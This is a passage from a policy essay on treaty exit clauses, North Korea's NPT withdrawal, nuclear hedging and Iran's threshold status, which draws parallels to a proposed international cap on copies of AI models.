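Some scholars, including Koremenos and Nau (2010) in *Exit, No Exit*, see the right to leave an agreement as a reason for states to join it. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) summarise the reasoning in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*. A withdrawal clause works as insurance, because a state can leave if others do or if conditions change. A long notice period protects the members that stay, because nobody can leave suddenly to exploit their restraint.

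Suppose A sees a four-in-five chance that a cap on copies will be worth 10 to it, and a one-in-five chance that conditions will change and A will lose 50. If A can never leave, joining is worth 8 − 10, or −2, so A stays out. If A can leave at a week's notice and limit its loss to 5, joining is worth 8 − 1, or 7. But if B gains 10 when A stays and loses 45 when A leaves suddenly, joining is worth 8 − 9, or −1, to B, so B refuses. If a longer notice period raises A's loss to 10 and cuts B's to 20, joining is worth 6 to A and 4 to B, and both sign.

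The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. Koremenos and Nau studied 86 agreements and found that longer notice periods tend to go with stronger incentives to defect. Peacock and colleagues examined 619 environmental treaties and their signatories, mainly between 2004 and 2014, and found that states were more likely to sign a treaty that required more than twelve months' notice than one that required exactly twelve. However, only about 2% of the treaties had such long periods, and states also tended to prefer the kind of clause they had signed before, which may be habit. The finding also concerns only the length of the notice period, so it does not show how many states would have stayed away if they had no right to leave.

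Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found exit clauses in 70% of a sample of international agreements. Only 13 agreements in the sample had no withdrawal provision, no fixed term and no escape clause (a clause that temporarily releases a member from some duties). She argues that details such as the notice period help keep cooperation stable by making the clauses harder to use opportunistically. The NPT's history is perhaps better evidence that exit clauses attract members, since its drafters included one partly to win over West Germany and Italy.

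The states that most want an easy exit may also be the most likely to use it. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* examines how states bargain with a country whose power is rising, and treats easier exit as one concession they can offer to get it to join. If A's AI were improving faster than B's, A would have reason to demand a short notice period for withdrawal as a condition of signing a cap. B might have to accept, even though A's gain from defecting would be growing faster than B's.

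### North Korea, 1985 to 2006

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of nuclear research assistance, according to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003). Members without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement, under which IAEA inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. North Korea did not accept one until 1992. The inspectors soon concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium, which can be used in bombs, than it had reported. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded special inspections of two storage sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

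North Korea said it was withdrawing because the United States and South Korea were holding a joint military exercise and because the IAEA's inspectors were biased. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council. Bunn and Rhinelander write that most of the Council's members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons, but that China would not agree. The Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, and North Korea declined. In June, with one day of the notice period left, North Korea opened direct talks with the United States and suspended its withdrawal.

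A year later the two countries came close to war. President Clinton's advisers were making the case to him for using force when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea to say that its leader, Kim Il Sung, was willing to negotiate. (Bunn and Timerbaev date this call to 1993, before the suspension, but Carter visited in June 1994.) The negotiations led to the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium production, let the IAEA verify this, and remain in the NPT. The United States promised shipments of fuel oil, two reactors less suited to making bombs, and steps towards normal relations.

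The freeze on plutonium lasted about eight years. It ended after October 2002, when American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. The Americans said North Korean officials had admitted it, but North Korea denied having made any such admission. Around the turn of the year North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the following day. Du Preez and Potter count a severe economic crisis and the slow implementation of the Agreed Framework among its motives.

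North Korea said it needed to give only one day's notice because all but one day of the three months had already passed in 1993. This argument is weak because the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but has no rule that lets a state pause the notice for ten years and then resume the count. If the 1993 notice still applied, North Korea also had to rely on the grounds it gave then, a military exercise and a dispute with inspectors, which were both a decade old. In 2003 it complained instead that President George W. Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States might attack it first. These complaints arguably came closer to meeting Article X's requirements, but relying on them would have meant starting a new three-month period.

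The Security Council did no more than it had ten years earlier. The IAEA's board referred the case to it in February, and the Council met on 9 April, a day before a new notice period would have ended. Its president told reporters that members had expressed concern. Du Preez and Potter suggest the response was mild because China and Russia opposed any role for the Council, the Iraq war had divided its members, and North Korea had said it would regard sanctions as a declaration of war.

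Christopher Ford, a former American official responsible for non-proliferation, recounts in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea only after it tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Council tightened them repeatedly until 2017, while North Korea carried out further tests and built missiles that can cross oceans. The NPT's members have never agreed whether North Korea is still one of them. In 2005 the G8 group of large economies urged it to return to "full compliance with the NPT", which implied that it had never left, but later UN appeals for it to rejoin implied that it had. According to Ford, officials at NPT conferences kept the North Korean nameplate behind the chair's desk, because either displaying it or throwing it away would have settled the question of membership.

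### The clause and its enforcement

Most of the failure lay in enforcement. In 1993 the notice period worked much as its drafters had hoped, giving other governments 89 days, within which North Korea suspended its withdrawal and began talks. In 2003 North Korea tried to skip the notice period, but the Security Council still had three months before the date on which most governments thought the withdrawal took effect, and its powers under the Charter continued after that. The Council had enough time and authority to act, but its permanent members did not agree on what to do.

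The NPT contains no penalties for breaking it, and Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, argues that this was deliberate. In her random sample of 234 agreements, 77 provide for punishment, including 47 of the 103 economic agreements but only 8 of the 47 on security. She suggests that states sometimes leave punishment out of the text because everyone understands that it may follow anyway. North Korea's case shows the risk of relying on informal punishment, which works only if the states able to punish are willing to do so. Ford believes that China and Russia tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons where it mainly troubles the United States and its allies. China itself said in 2003 that a critical statement would complicate diplomacy, and it later hosted the talks.

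The clause also has a gap that its drafters overlooked. A state can leave while it is breaking the treaty, and the inspections that membership requires end when it goes. North Korea kept its reactor, plutonium and trained scientists. A stricter clause would have put North Korea more clearly in the wrong, but it was already violating its safeguards agreement and had faced few consequences, so another rule would have mattered only if somebody had been prepared to enforce it.

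An exit clause would probably be riskier in a cap on AI copies than it has been in the NPT, which only one member has left in fifty years. Most NPT members never had much use for a bomb, which is expensive, earns no money and alarms neighbouring countries. Extra copies of a capable AI model would earn money from the first day, so almost any party with spare chips would be somewhat tempted to leave.

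### Proposals to make leaving harder

Governments and former officials responded to North Korea's withdrawal with several proposals. Most would keep the right to withdraw but reduce what a state gains by using it. In 2004, Germany proposed that a departing state should remain liable for breaches it committed as a member. A panel of senior figures appointed by the UN secretary-general recommended the same and added that any notice of withdrawal should immediately lead to an inspection of the state's compliance. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention already supports continued liability in principle. Germany also wanted to bar states in breach of the treaty from withdrawing, a much larger change.

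Other proposals dealt with the nuclear materials, equipment and technology that a state had obtained from others while it was a member. France argued that a withdrawing state should lose the use of these and return them. The European Union took up the idea in 2005 and proposed that the state be required to freeze such facilities so that they could be dismantled or returned under IAEA supervision.

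It is unclear how much this would have taken from North Korea. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that its main reactor was copied from a British one whose design was public, and that the uranium probably came largely from its own mines. The Soviet Union had begun training North Korean scientists in the 1950s, long before North Korea joined the NPT. A cap on AI copies would have a similar difficulty, because a supplier could demand its chips back from a state that withdrew but could not recover model weights that the state had already copied or the experience of the engineers who ran them.

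Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's inspection work when North Korea withdrew, proposed the most complete plan. Goldschmidt (2020), in *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*, accepts that nobody can deny states the right to leave, and looks for ways to dissuade them from using it. He wanted the Security Council to pass a binding resolution that would apply to every country, before anyone knew which would withdraw next. As Ford describes the plan, any notice of withdrawal would automatically count as a threat to international peace, the finding the Council needs before it can impose sanctions. A milder version would apply only to states that the IAEA had already found in breach.

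The resolution would also have kept inspectors in place. A standard NPT safeguards agreement lapses when a state leaves the treaty, but the IAEA has an older type of agreement that does not depend on membership. Goldschmidt wanted these older agreements to cover a departing state's most sensitive facilities permanently, and wanted supplier countries to require them before selling any nuclear equipment. The state would also have had to keep all previously inspected material out of weapons.

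Very little came of any of this. The 2005 NPT conference ended without agreement on anything substantive. In 2009 the Security Council passed Resolution 1887, which encouraged suppliers to require the return of their goods after a withdrawal but did not oblige them to. Ford gives several explanations. Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey have an interest in keeping withdrawal available as an option. Iran was still threatening to withdraw in June 2025, as IRNA's *Iran warns it may withdraw from N.P.T. if U.N. sanctions are reinstated* (2025) reported. China and Russia did not want to bind themselves. Many developing countries consider the treaty unfair because the five nuclear powers have kept their weapons, and they oppose anything that would place tighter limits on the other members.

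Ford rejects that complaint but has reservations about blocking withdrawal. He thinks it would be unfair to rewrite the terms after states joined a treaty that included a right to leave. He can also imagine a justified withdrawal, for instance by Poland or South Korea if its alliance with the United States had collapsed and it faced invasion by a nuclear power. He proposes instead that like-minded governments act without the Council. They could pass laws that automatically impose sanctions on a violator that withdraws, write return clauses into their supply contracts, and strengthen their alliances so that no ally feels it needs a bomb. These measures would not require Chinese or Russian votes, but they would have less force than a binding resolution.

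For a cap on AI copies, the timing of these proposals may matter more than their content. After 2003 everyone could guess which countries a new rule would affect, and those countries and their friends resisted it. States negotiating a new agreement could settle the consequences of withdrawal before anyone signs. Even then, a state that expected its AI to improve fastest would have reason to object.

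### Law-abiding states that left

North Korea withdrew after inspectors caught it cheating. The United States took a different course with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which it and the Soviet Union had restricted defences against each other's missiles. President Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. In *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) take a strict view of North Korea's withdrawal but judge the American one lawful.

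Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, compares the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty with North Korea's from the NPT. The United States left because its planned missile defences would have violated the treaty, whereas North Korea left after committing a violation. He found neither government's stated reasons persuasive. Writing soon afterwards, he said that neither had suffered any negative consequences, and he feared that this would make it easier for others to leave treaties in the same way. His claim about consequences is a little too strong for the United States. As Bunn and Timerbaev note, Russia's parliament had made its approval of START II, a treaty reducing nuclear arsenals, conditional on the ABM Treaty, so the American withdrawal ended START II as well. But the two countries signed a replacement in 2002, and the United States gave up little for the freedom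 to build its missile defences.

The ABM Treaty is in some ways a closer parallel to a cap on copies than the NPT is. Two rivals each agreed not to build something they were able to build. Thirty years later, one of them wanted the forbidden technology more than it wanted the agreement and withdrew under the exit clause, which even perfect inspections would not have prevented.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. They gave notice in the summer of 2025, citing the threat from Russia, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The treaty requires six months' notice, and a state that is at war when the notice period ends must keep to the ban until the war is over. This rule stops governments from abandoning the ban just when mines would be most useful to them, but it also gives a government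 that fears a war a reason to leave early. Parties to a cap on AI copies might react in the same way to a clause that forbade withdrawal during a crisis.

The five left because of Russia, which had never joined the treaty, and not because of a quarrel with its other members. A cap on copies could likewise lose members if a country with many chips stayed outside it, even if every party had kept its promises.

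## Stopping just short of the bomb: nuclear hedging and threshold states

A state can benefit from the right to leave an agreement without ever leaving. It can remain a member while it gathers what it would need to break the limit, as some NPT members have done with uranium, plutonium and trained physicists.

In 2002, the political scientist Ariel Levite described the strategy, which he called nuclear hedging, as lying between pursuing the bomb and giving up a weapons programme. Many officials in the 1960s had feared that nuclear weapons would spread to dozens of countries. Levite thought hedging helped to explain why this did not happen, because many states had kept the option of building a bomb without taking it up. He considered buying time the most important part of any policy to stop the spread, because an undecided government may still decide against the bomb.

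### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Levite returned to the subject in July 2026 in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), written with Toby Dalton, a colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. They complain that experts often use "latency" and "hedging" interchangeably. They distinguish the two by intent, since only a hedging state has built up its technology to keep the option of a bomb. In their account, a threshold state could have at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. A state that has already made the core and the other components is past the threshold, because assembling them takes only hours or days. India and Pakistan were in this position in the 1990s.

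Two states may run identical centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, one to fuel its power stations and the other to keep a bomb within reach. Levite and Dalton expect a threshold state to have a plan for turning its capabilities into weapons quickly, and some idea of how to use its position politically. Both may be known only to a few officials, who may disagree with one another, put off a decision or change their minds during a programme that lasts for decades.

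Vipin Narang, another political scientist, distinguished three varieties of hedging in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). Technical hedgers have acquired many of the building blocks of a bomb, often through civilian research, but have made no political decision to aim for one. This overlaps with what Levite and Dalton call latency. Insurance hedgers, such as Japan and West Germany, shorten their path to a bomb in case a threat grows or an ally stops protecting them. Hard hedgers, as India was for many years, go further with weapons work, but their leaders hold back from the final steps, often because of domestic disagreement. The varieties suggest different warning signs. An insurance hedger might move closer to a bomb after a quarrel with its ally, and a hard hedger after a change of government.

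### Five attributes and one usual measure

Levite and Dalton list five attributes that a threshold state develops, not necessarily at the same speed. The first is *fissile material*, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that forms the core of a bomb. The second is *weaponisation and system integration*, which means building a warhead around the core and designing it to explode on demand and not by accident. The third is a *delivery vehicle* for the warhead, such as a missile. The fourth is *militarisation*, in which the armed forces prepare to store, protect, move and fire the weapon under a clear chain of command. The fifth is a *policy and strategy* for holding the programme just short of the bomb, using it for political gain, and finishing quickly if the state's leaders decide to.

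Analysts mostly measure only the fissile material, because it is the hardest ingredient to obtain, the factories that make it are fairly visible, and inspectors can weigh it. The IAEA estimates that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Breakout time usually means how long a state would need to produce that much. The IAEA's mandate also encourages this focus, because it covers nuclear material and the activities connected with it. No international body has a standing mandate to inspect warhead designs or missiles.

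The enrichment percentages in news reports can be misleading because most of the work comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, only about 7 are uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which enrichment removes. At 3.67% uranium-235, a level suitable for power stations, about 200 of the original 1,000 atoms remain. At 60% about 12 remain, and at the 90% typical of weapons about 8, so going from 60% to 90% removes only about four more atoms. By the standard formula for separation work, a state that has reached 60% has done roughly 99% of the work of reaching 90%.

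A state with a large stock of uranium might still need a long time to design a warhead that fits on a missile, while a state with finished designs and good missiles could be closer to a usable weapon than its small stockpile suggests. Breakout estimates also tend to assume that the state races openly. A secret effort, or "sneak-out", would probably take longer but give less warning.

The people making the estimates also have biases. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically possible. Foreign experts, who usually come from countries with long-established arsenals, may assume that a new programme will be as cautious as their own was. Levite and Dalton conclude that any assessment of how close a state is to a bomb will be partly subjective. This is a problem for an agreement that must respond before a state crosses the line, because its members may disagree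 about how close the state is.

### Why the treaty leaves room for threshold states

Under Article II of the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but the treaty does not define "manufacture". In *Going, Going, Gone?*, a legal study of whether Iran could leave the NPT, Evans (2021) found wide though not universal support for a narrow reading, in which a state breaks its promise only when it physically makes a complete device or, at the broadest, assembles the key parts of one. Enriching uranium or building an empty warhead shell would not break the promise under this reading.

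The negotiating history supports the narrow reading. The Soviet Union proposed also forbidding "preparing to manufacture" nuclear weapons, but the American delegation rejected this. Other agreements go further. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, prohibits developing chemical weapons as well as making them. Evans accepts that work breaks the NPT if its only reasonable purpose is to help build a bomb. But much of what a threshold state does has some other conceivable purpose. Levite and Dalton note that enriching uranium beyond 20% and casting it as metal have few legitimate civilian uses, yet no general rule forbids either.

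Safeguards do not prevent hedging, because inspectors check only whether a state has declared its nuclear material correctly and completely. A state can declare every gram and still accumulate enough material for several bombs. Levite and Dalton warn that it may even use the inspectors' reports to prove to the world how far its nuclear program has advanced.

According to Levite and Dalton, the negotiators understood this and accepted it to get governments to join. Governments that had considered building a bomb would renounce it only if they could return to it in an emergency. They could legally withdraw at three months' notice and then use their civilian facilities to build one. If those facilities had been banned, the right to withdraw would have been much less useful to them.

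The bargain relied on the assumptions that weapons-grade material would remain difficult to make and harder to hide, and that states without nuclear weapons would not stockpile it under a false pretext. Centrifuges have since weakened the first assumption, because they let a state enrich uranium in smaller and less conspicuous buildings than the negotiators imagined. The activities permitted below the limit have therefore become more dangerous, although the text has not changed.

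### What hedging states hope to gain

Hedging lets a government postpone a decision that would be hard to reverse. The government can tell supporters of a bomb that the country could soon have one, and opponents that it has not built one. In the 1970s and 1980s, Taiwanese officials named threshold status as their aim early in the programme. Because the treaty does not forbid threshold status, a government can hold it without admitting wrongdoing and give it up without losing face.

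Levite and Dalton think leverage may be the strongest attraction of hedging. A state visibly approaching the bomb can ask for something in return for stopping. Sweden explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and obtained American help with civilian nuclear energy and a tacit promise of protection. Italy drew American attention to a joint weapons project with France and Germany, then gave up the project and gained a part in NATO's nuclear sharing, under which allies would help deliver American bombs in a war.

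A hedging state may also want to influence its enemies. It can threaten to build a bomb if they attack it or build one themselves. Saudi leaders, for example, have said they would build one if Iran did. A hedging state can also use the threat aggressively, by supporting armed groups abroad and counting on its enemies to limit their response for fear of provoking it into building a bomb. Levite and Dalton see signs of this in Iran's conduct.

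The strategy works on an enemy only if both its threat and its promise are credible. Suppose A warns B that it will build a bomb if B attacks. B has to believe that A can build one and that A won't if B leaves it alone. Evidence that supports the threat, such as a growing stock of near-weapons-grade uranium, makes the promise harder to believe.

Misreading is therefore a constant danger. If rivals underestimate the programme, the hedging state gains nothing and may feel it has to push on until they notice. If they overestimate it, they may impose sanctions, sabotage the programme or bomb it. Even if nothing goes wrong, the state has to keep spending, because plants wear out and skilled staff leave. Scientists may also push the programme further than their government has authorised, and politicians may ask why the country pays to be close to having a bomb without the security of owning one.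 Levite and Dalton suggest that India's decision to test weapons in 1998 may have followed this logic.

### Iran's path to the threshold

Iran has been a member of the NPT since 1970. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and American intelligence agencies later concluded that it had run a weapons programme until 2003. Iran kept enriching uranium after that and said the work was peaceful.

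Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted strict limits, including a 3.67% cap on uranium enrichment (Washington Times, 2026), in exchange for sanctions relief. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In January 2020, after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran stopped observing the deal's limits altogether. It still admitted IAEA inspectors, as Evans notes, and so remained inside the NPT while leaving the stricter agreement. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

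People disagree about how much the American withdrawal changed. New Paradigms Forum's *A Time of Strategic Flux in the Middle East* harshly criticizes the deal, arguing that it would have allowed Iran to build up the same capacity later. Even on that view, the withdrawal made the buildup happen sooner. Iran had kept its engineers and much of its equipment, so it could reverse its concessions within a few years.

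Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60% grew from 274.8 kilograms in February 2025 to 408.6 kilograms by 17 May, according to an IAEA document reported by Fortune (2025). At 60%, that stock contained about 245 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly ten times the IAEA's figure for one bomb. The increase since February alone was enough for about three bombs, if Iran enriched the material further. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, pointed out that no other country without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to that level.

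Iranian officials advertised their country's threshold status. Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television in February 2024 that Iran had crossed every threshold of nuclear science. He compared the programme to a car whose engine and gearbox were ready, each with its own purpose. American and IAEA officials gave similar descriptions, and by then the main uncertainty was what Iran's leaders intended.

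On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, so Iran's hedging had been less lawful than it claimed. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day.

### Two wars and a missing stockpile

The United States joined the attack, and the fighting lasted twelve days. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating. Iran then shut inspectors out of the bombed sites. In September 2025 it agreed in Cairo to let inspections resume, but the UN reimposed sanctions later that month and Iran stopped implementing the agreement, according to PBS. In late 2025, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*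 judged that Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% had probably survived. Such material is technically usable in a bomb without further enrichment.

The United States and Iran resumed talks early in 2026. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) notes that negotiators met in Geneva for a third round less than 48 hours before the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. The first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. When a ceasefire took effect in April, PBS reported that all of Iran's highly enriched uranium was still in the country, probably buried under the bombed sites.

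On 17 June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad that set aside 60 days for negotiating nuclear limits. Iran repeated its promise not to build nuclear weapons. According to Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU*, a final agreement would at least have required Iran to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, but not to send it abroad. Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* reported that Trump had moved from demanding a permanent end to enrichment to accepting a 15-year suspension, while Iran wanted a shorter one. The memorandum expired on 17 August. The peace talks it provided for never took place, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026).

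In November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to the bombed sites. Its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. It did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA report covered in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the interruption confused the victim with the aggressor, as the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). His argument has some force, since the inspectors had been working in Iran until the bombing began. But Iran's safeguards agreement still obliges it to let them in.

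### The withdrawal bills

Iran has repeatedly threatened to leave the NPT since 2018. In September 2026, lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to the board that sets parliament's agenda, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Five days later, the president said he wanted to return to the expired memorandum with the United States, Ayobami reported in *Iran president says Tehran wants return to memorandum with US* (2026). By November, calls to reconsider membership were also coming from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader.

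On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that members had registered several bills to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He added that parliament would act urgently once the country's leadership agreed (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026). Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, had earlier said that Iran might leave if the war resumed. Iran was still a party to the treaty in late November.

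Iran is thus treating its membership much as it treated its uranium, by preparing the decisive step without taking it. An unpassed bill may give it some leverage over governments that want inspectors to return. Passing it would start the three-month notice period and might provoke another attack before the period ended.

The bombing has also improved Iran's legal case for leaving. Evans thought in 2021 that American sanctions and the killing of Soleimani already gave Iran more defensible grounds than North Korea or the United States had offered for their treaty withdrawals. Two bombing campaigns against nuclear sites come much closer to the "extraordinary events" that Article X requires.

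### Did the threshold protect Iran?

Iran stopped just short of a bomb, and two nuclear-armed states attacked it twice in nine months, destroyed its enrichment plants and killed its leader. This is strong evidence against any general claim that a bomb "only a screwdriver away" deters nearly as well as one on display, as some Israeli leaders reportedly believed. If that claim were true, a state could have most of the bomb's benefits without the sanctions and isolation that follow from building it. *A Time of Strategic Flux* concludes that being close to a bomb does not bring the security some had expected. Levite and Dalton think Iran's leaders could reasonably regret having stopped short, especially when they compare themselves with North Korea.

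The years before the attack are harder to interpret. In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly drew a red line at 20% enrichment. Iran went well past it, but Israel did not bomb its enrichment plants until the middle of 2025. Levite and Dalton believe that Israel acted only after it apparently concluded that Iran was moving beyond the threshold. (Levite was a senior official of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission from 2002 to 2007.) If they are right, being at the threshold may have given Iran some protection while Israel thought it would stay there. But Israel had other reasons to wait, including doubts about whether bombing would do lasting good. Levite and Dalton find that governments facing a threshold state generally put off a decision, hoping to learn more or leave the problem to a successor.

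The evidence on bargaining is also mixed. *Iran's Nuclear Leverage Survives the War*, an analysis from the Arab Center Washington DC, argues the claim in its title. The Islamabad memorandum supports that claim, since it offered Iran significant sanctions relief. But the memorandum was also meant to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, as Arms Control Association's *Trump's $100 Billion Iran War Mistake* makes clear. Control over a shipping route for much of the world's oil would have given Iran leverage without any uranium. The memorandum lapsed before Iran had secured a final agreement.

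The time needed to carry out a threat explains part of this record. A state with a finished bomb can retaliate at once, but a threshold state needs months, during which an enemy with good intelligence and long-range aircraft can destroy its facilities. Threshold status should therefore work poorly against an enemy that is ready to attack, and better against slower dangers, such as an ally losing interest or a rival starting its own programme. Sweden and Italy gained something from hedging because they were bargaining with a friendly power.

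Trying to finish a bomb would still not necessarily have made Iran safer. It would have had to get through the same vulnerable months while its enemies had even more reason to strike. North Korea got through them, but it could have answered an attack by shelling Seoul with conventional artillery.

### What the strikes achieved

The strikes on Iran gained time. The country's known enrichment plants no longer work, and there is no public evidence that it has built a bomb since. By Levite's old standard, which treats delay as the main aim, the strikes were a partial success.

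However, it also left inspectors knowing less. In May 2025 they could state the size of Iran's stockpile of 60% enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but a year and a half later they could not say where the material was. If it lies under rubble, Iran's breakout time is much longer. If Iran has recovered some of it and has a few hidden centrifuges, the time could be short, and nobody outside would know. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* adds that bombing cannot remove a country's ability to build a bomb, because the knowledge of how to do it survives.

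Earlier attacks had mixed results. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret programme, but Syria did not visibly try again after Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007. Levite and Dalton write that governments hold back from attacking threshold states because they fear that a successful strike will only delay the bomb and will persuade the target that it needs one. The debate in Iran's parliament shows that some of its politicians have drawn that lesson, though the country's leaders had not acted on it by November 2026.

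### Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Sweden and India

Japan has been able to separate plutonium since the 1970s and could probably build a weapon within months, so on capability alone it is near the threshold. Levite and Dalton find little public evidence that it has an active plan, which would make it latent in their terms, while Narang counts it as an insurance hedger. This disagreement matters less because the United States trusts Japan and agreed in 1988 to let it enrich uranium and separate plutonium, but has not given South Korea the same permission. How other states react to a capability therefore depends heavily on which state has it.

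South Korea tried to acquire the means to make a bomb in the 1970s, and the United States threatened to withdraw its protection unless the work stopped. Taiwan's programme lasted until 1988, when a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist fled to the United States with information about it and the American government made Taiwan shut it down. Sweden gave up its plans during the 1960s, after years of argument within the governing party. All three remained capable industrial countries with nuclear power stations, so they had moved back from the threshold but kept some means of approaching it again.

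India did cross the threshold, though slowly. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974, called the test peaceful, and did not begin making weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s. It tested them in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power. India never joined the NPT, so no treaty barred it from building them. Still, a state can stay near the threshold for well over a decade and then cross it, so a long pause is weak evidence that it has decided permanently against building weapons.

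### Why most states turned back

Some thirty states explored nuclear weapons or a threshold capability between the 1950s and the 1980s. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built weapons, and most experts assume that Israel did too. Outside powers have so far stopped Iraq and Iran. Nearly all the others halted or reversed course. Levite and Dalton offer several explanations but say that nobody can prove any of them.

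Security guarantees probably did a great deal to keep states from building the bomb. The United States promised to defend its NATO allies, and it offered nuclear sharing to Germany and Italy, which had considered weapons most seriously. It made separate commitments to Japan, South Korea and Australia. The effect of these guarantees is hard to separate from that of pressure, because the United States supplied both. South Korea stopped its weapons program when the United States threatened to withdraw its protection, and the threat worked because South Korea valued that protection. Guarantees explain the behavior of American allies well, but they explain little about a state like Iran, which had no protector it feared losing.

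Cost is a less satisfying explanation, because it can lead a government either to give up or to build weapons. Levite and Dalton suggest that some leaders gave up because threshold status would have cost more than it was worth, but that Pakistan and North Korea built weapons because stopping at the threshold would have been nearly as costly and risky as going on. To predict which a government will do, an analyst would have to know how much danger its leaders think they face.

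Domestic opposition clearly mattered in some democracies. Many Japanese have rejected nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and when the prime minister announced in 2025 that her government would review its non-nuclear principles, she met resistance at home. Opponents may also fear that a large programme would become impossible to stop, because the scientists, officials and companies working on it would want to continue. That fear would give opponents a reason to object long before the country reaches the threshold.

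The number of states that turned back is somewhat less reassuring than it looks, because South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden all stopped while they still lacked important parts of a weapons capability, above all enough separated plutonium. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea came closer, and all built bombs, although South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. Japan is the main example of a state that has stayed that close for decades without either building a bomb or retreating. Perhaps states that badly want a bomb are more likely to get that far, or perhaps turning back becomes harder as a state gets closer. In either case, outsiders have the best chance of changing a state's course early.

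If American security guarantees were the main restraint on allies, hedging should become more common as allies lose faith in them. There are early signs of this. Poland's president has called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential". Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law in June 2026, though that may have more to do with hosting allied weapons than with making its own. In South Korea, many politicians now openly argue for "nuclear latency". This counts as hedging in Levite and Dalton's terms, because these politicians want the capability for its potential to produce weapons.

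## What hedging would look like under a cap on AI copies

A government hedging against a cap on AI copies would need far less preparation than one hedging towards a bomb. The nuclear terms still apply, but the times involved shrink from months to hours because starting another copy is quicker than building a warhead. Any account of how states would behave under such a cap is an inference from nuclear history and measurements of AI hardware.

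### Spare chips, stored weights and a plan

Under a cap on copies, the latent ability to exceed the cap would come from ordinary computing capacity, which grows through commerce without any government decision. Emberson, of the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

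Hedging would begin when a government deliberately kept the capacity to run more copies than the cap allows. Besides chips, it would need electricity and cooling, weights stored where the chips can load them, and management software able to give tasks to millions of extra copies and check the results. Most of the five attributes that Levite and Dalton list for a nuclear threshold state have a rough counterpart here. Chips and power correspond to fissile material, and weights and software to a warhead design. Instead of an army trained to move and fire missiles, the state would need ministries or companies with work ready for the extra copies. It would also need a policy of not running those copies and a quick way to reverse that policy. Only the delivery vehicle has no counterpart, since copies work over existing networks.

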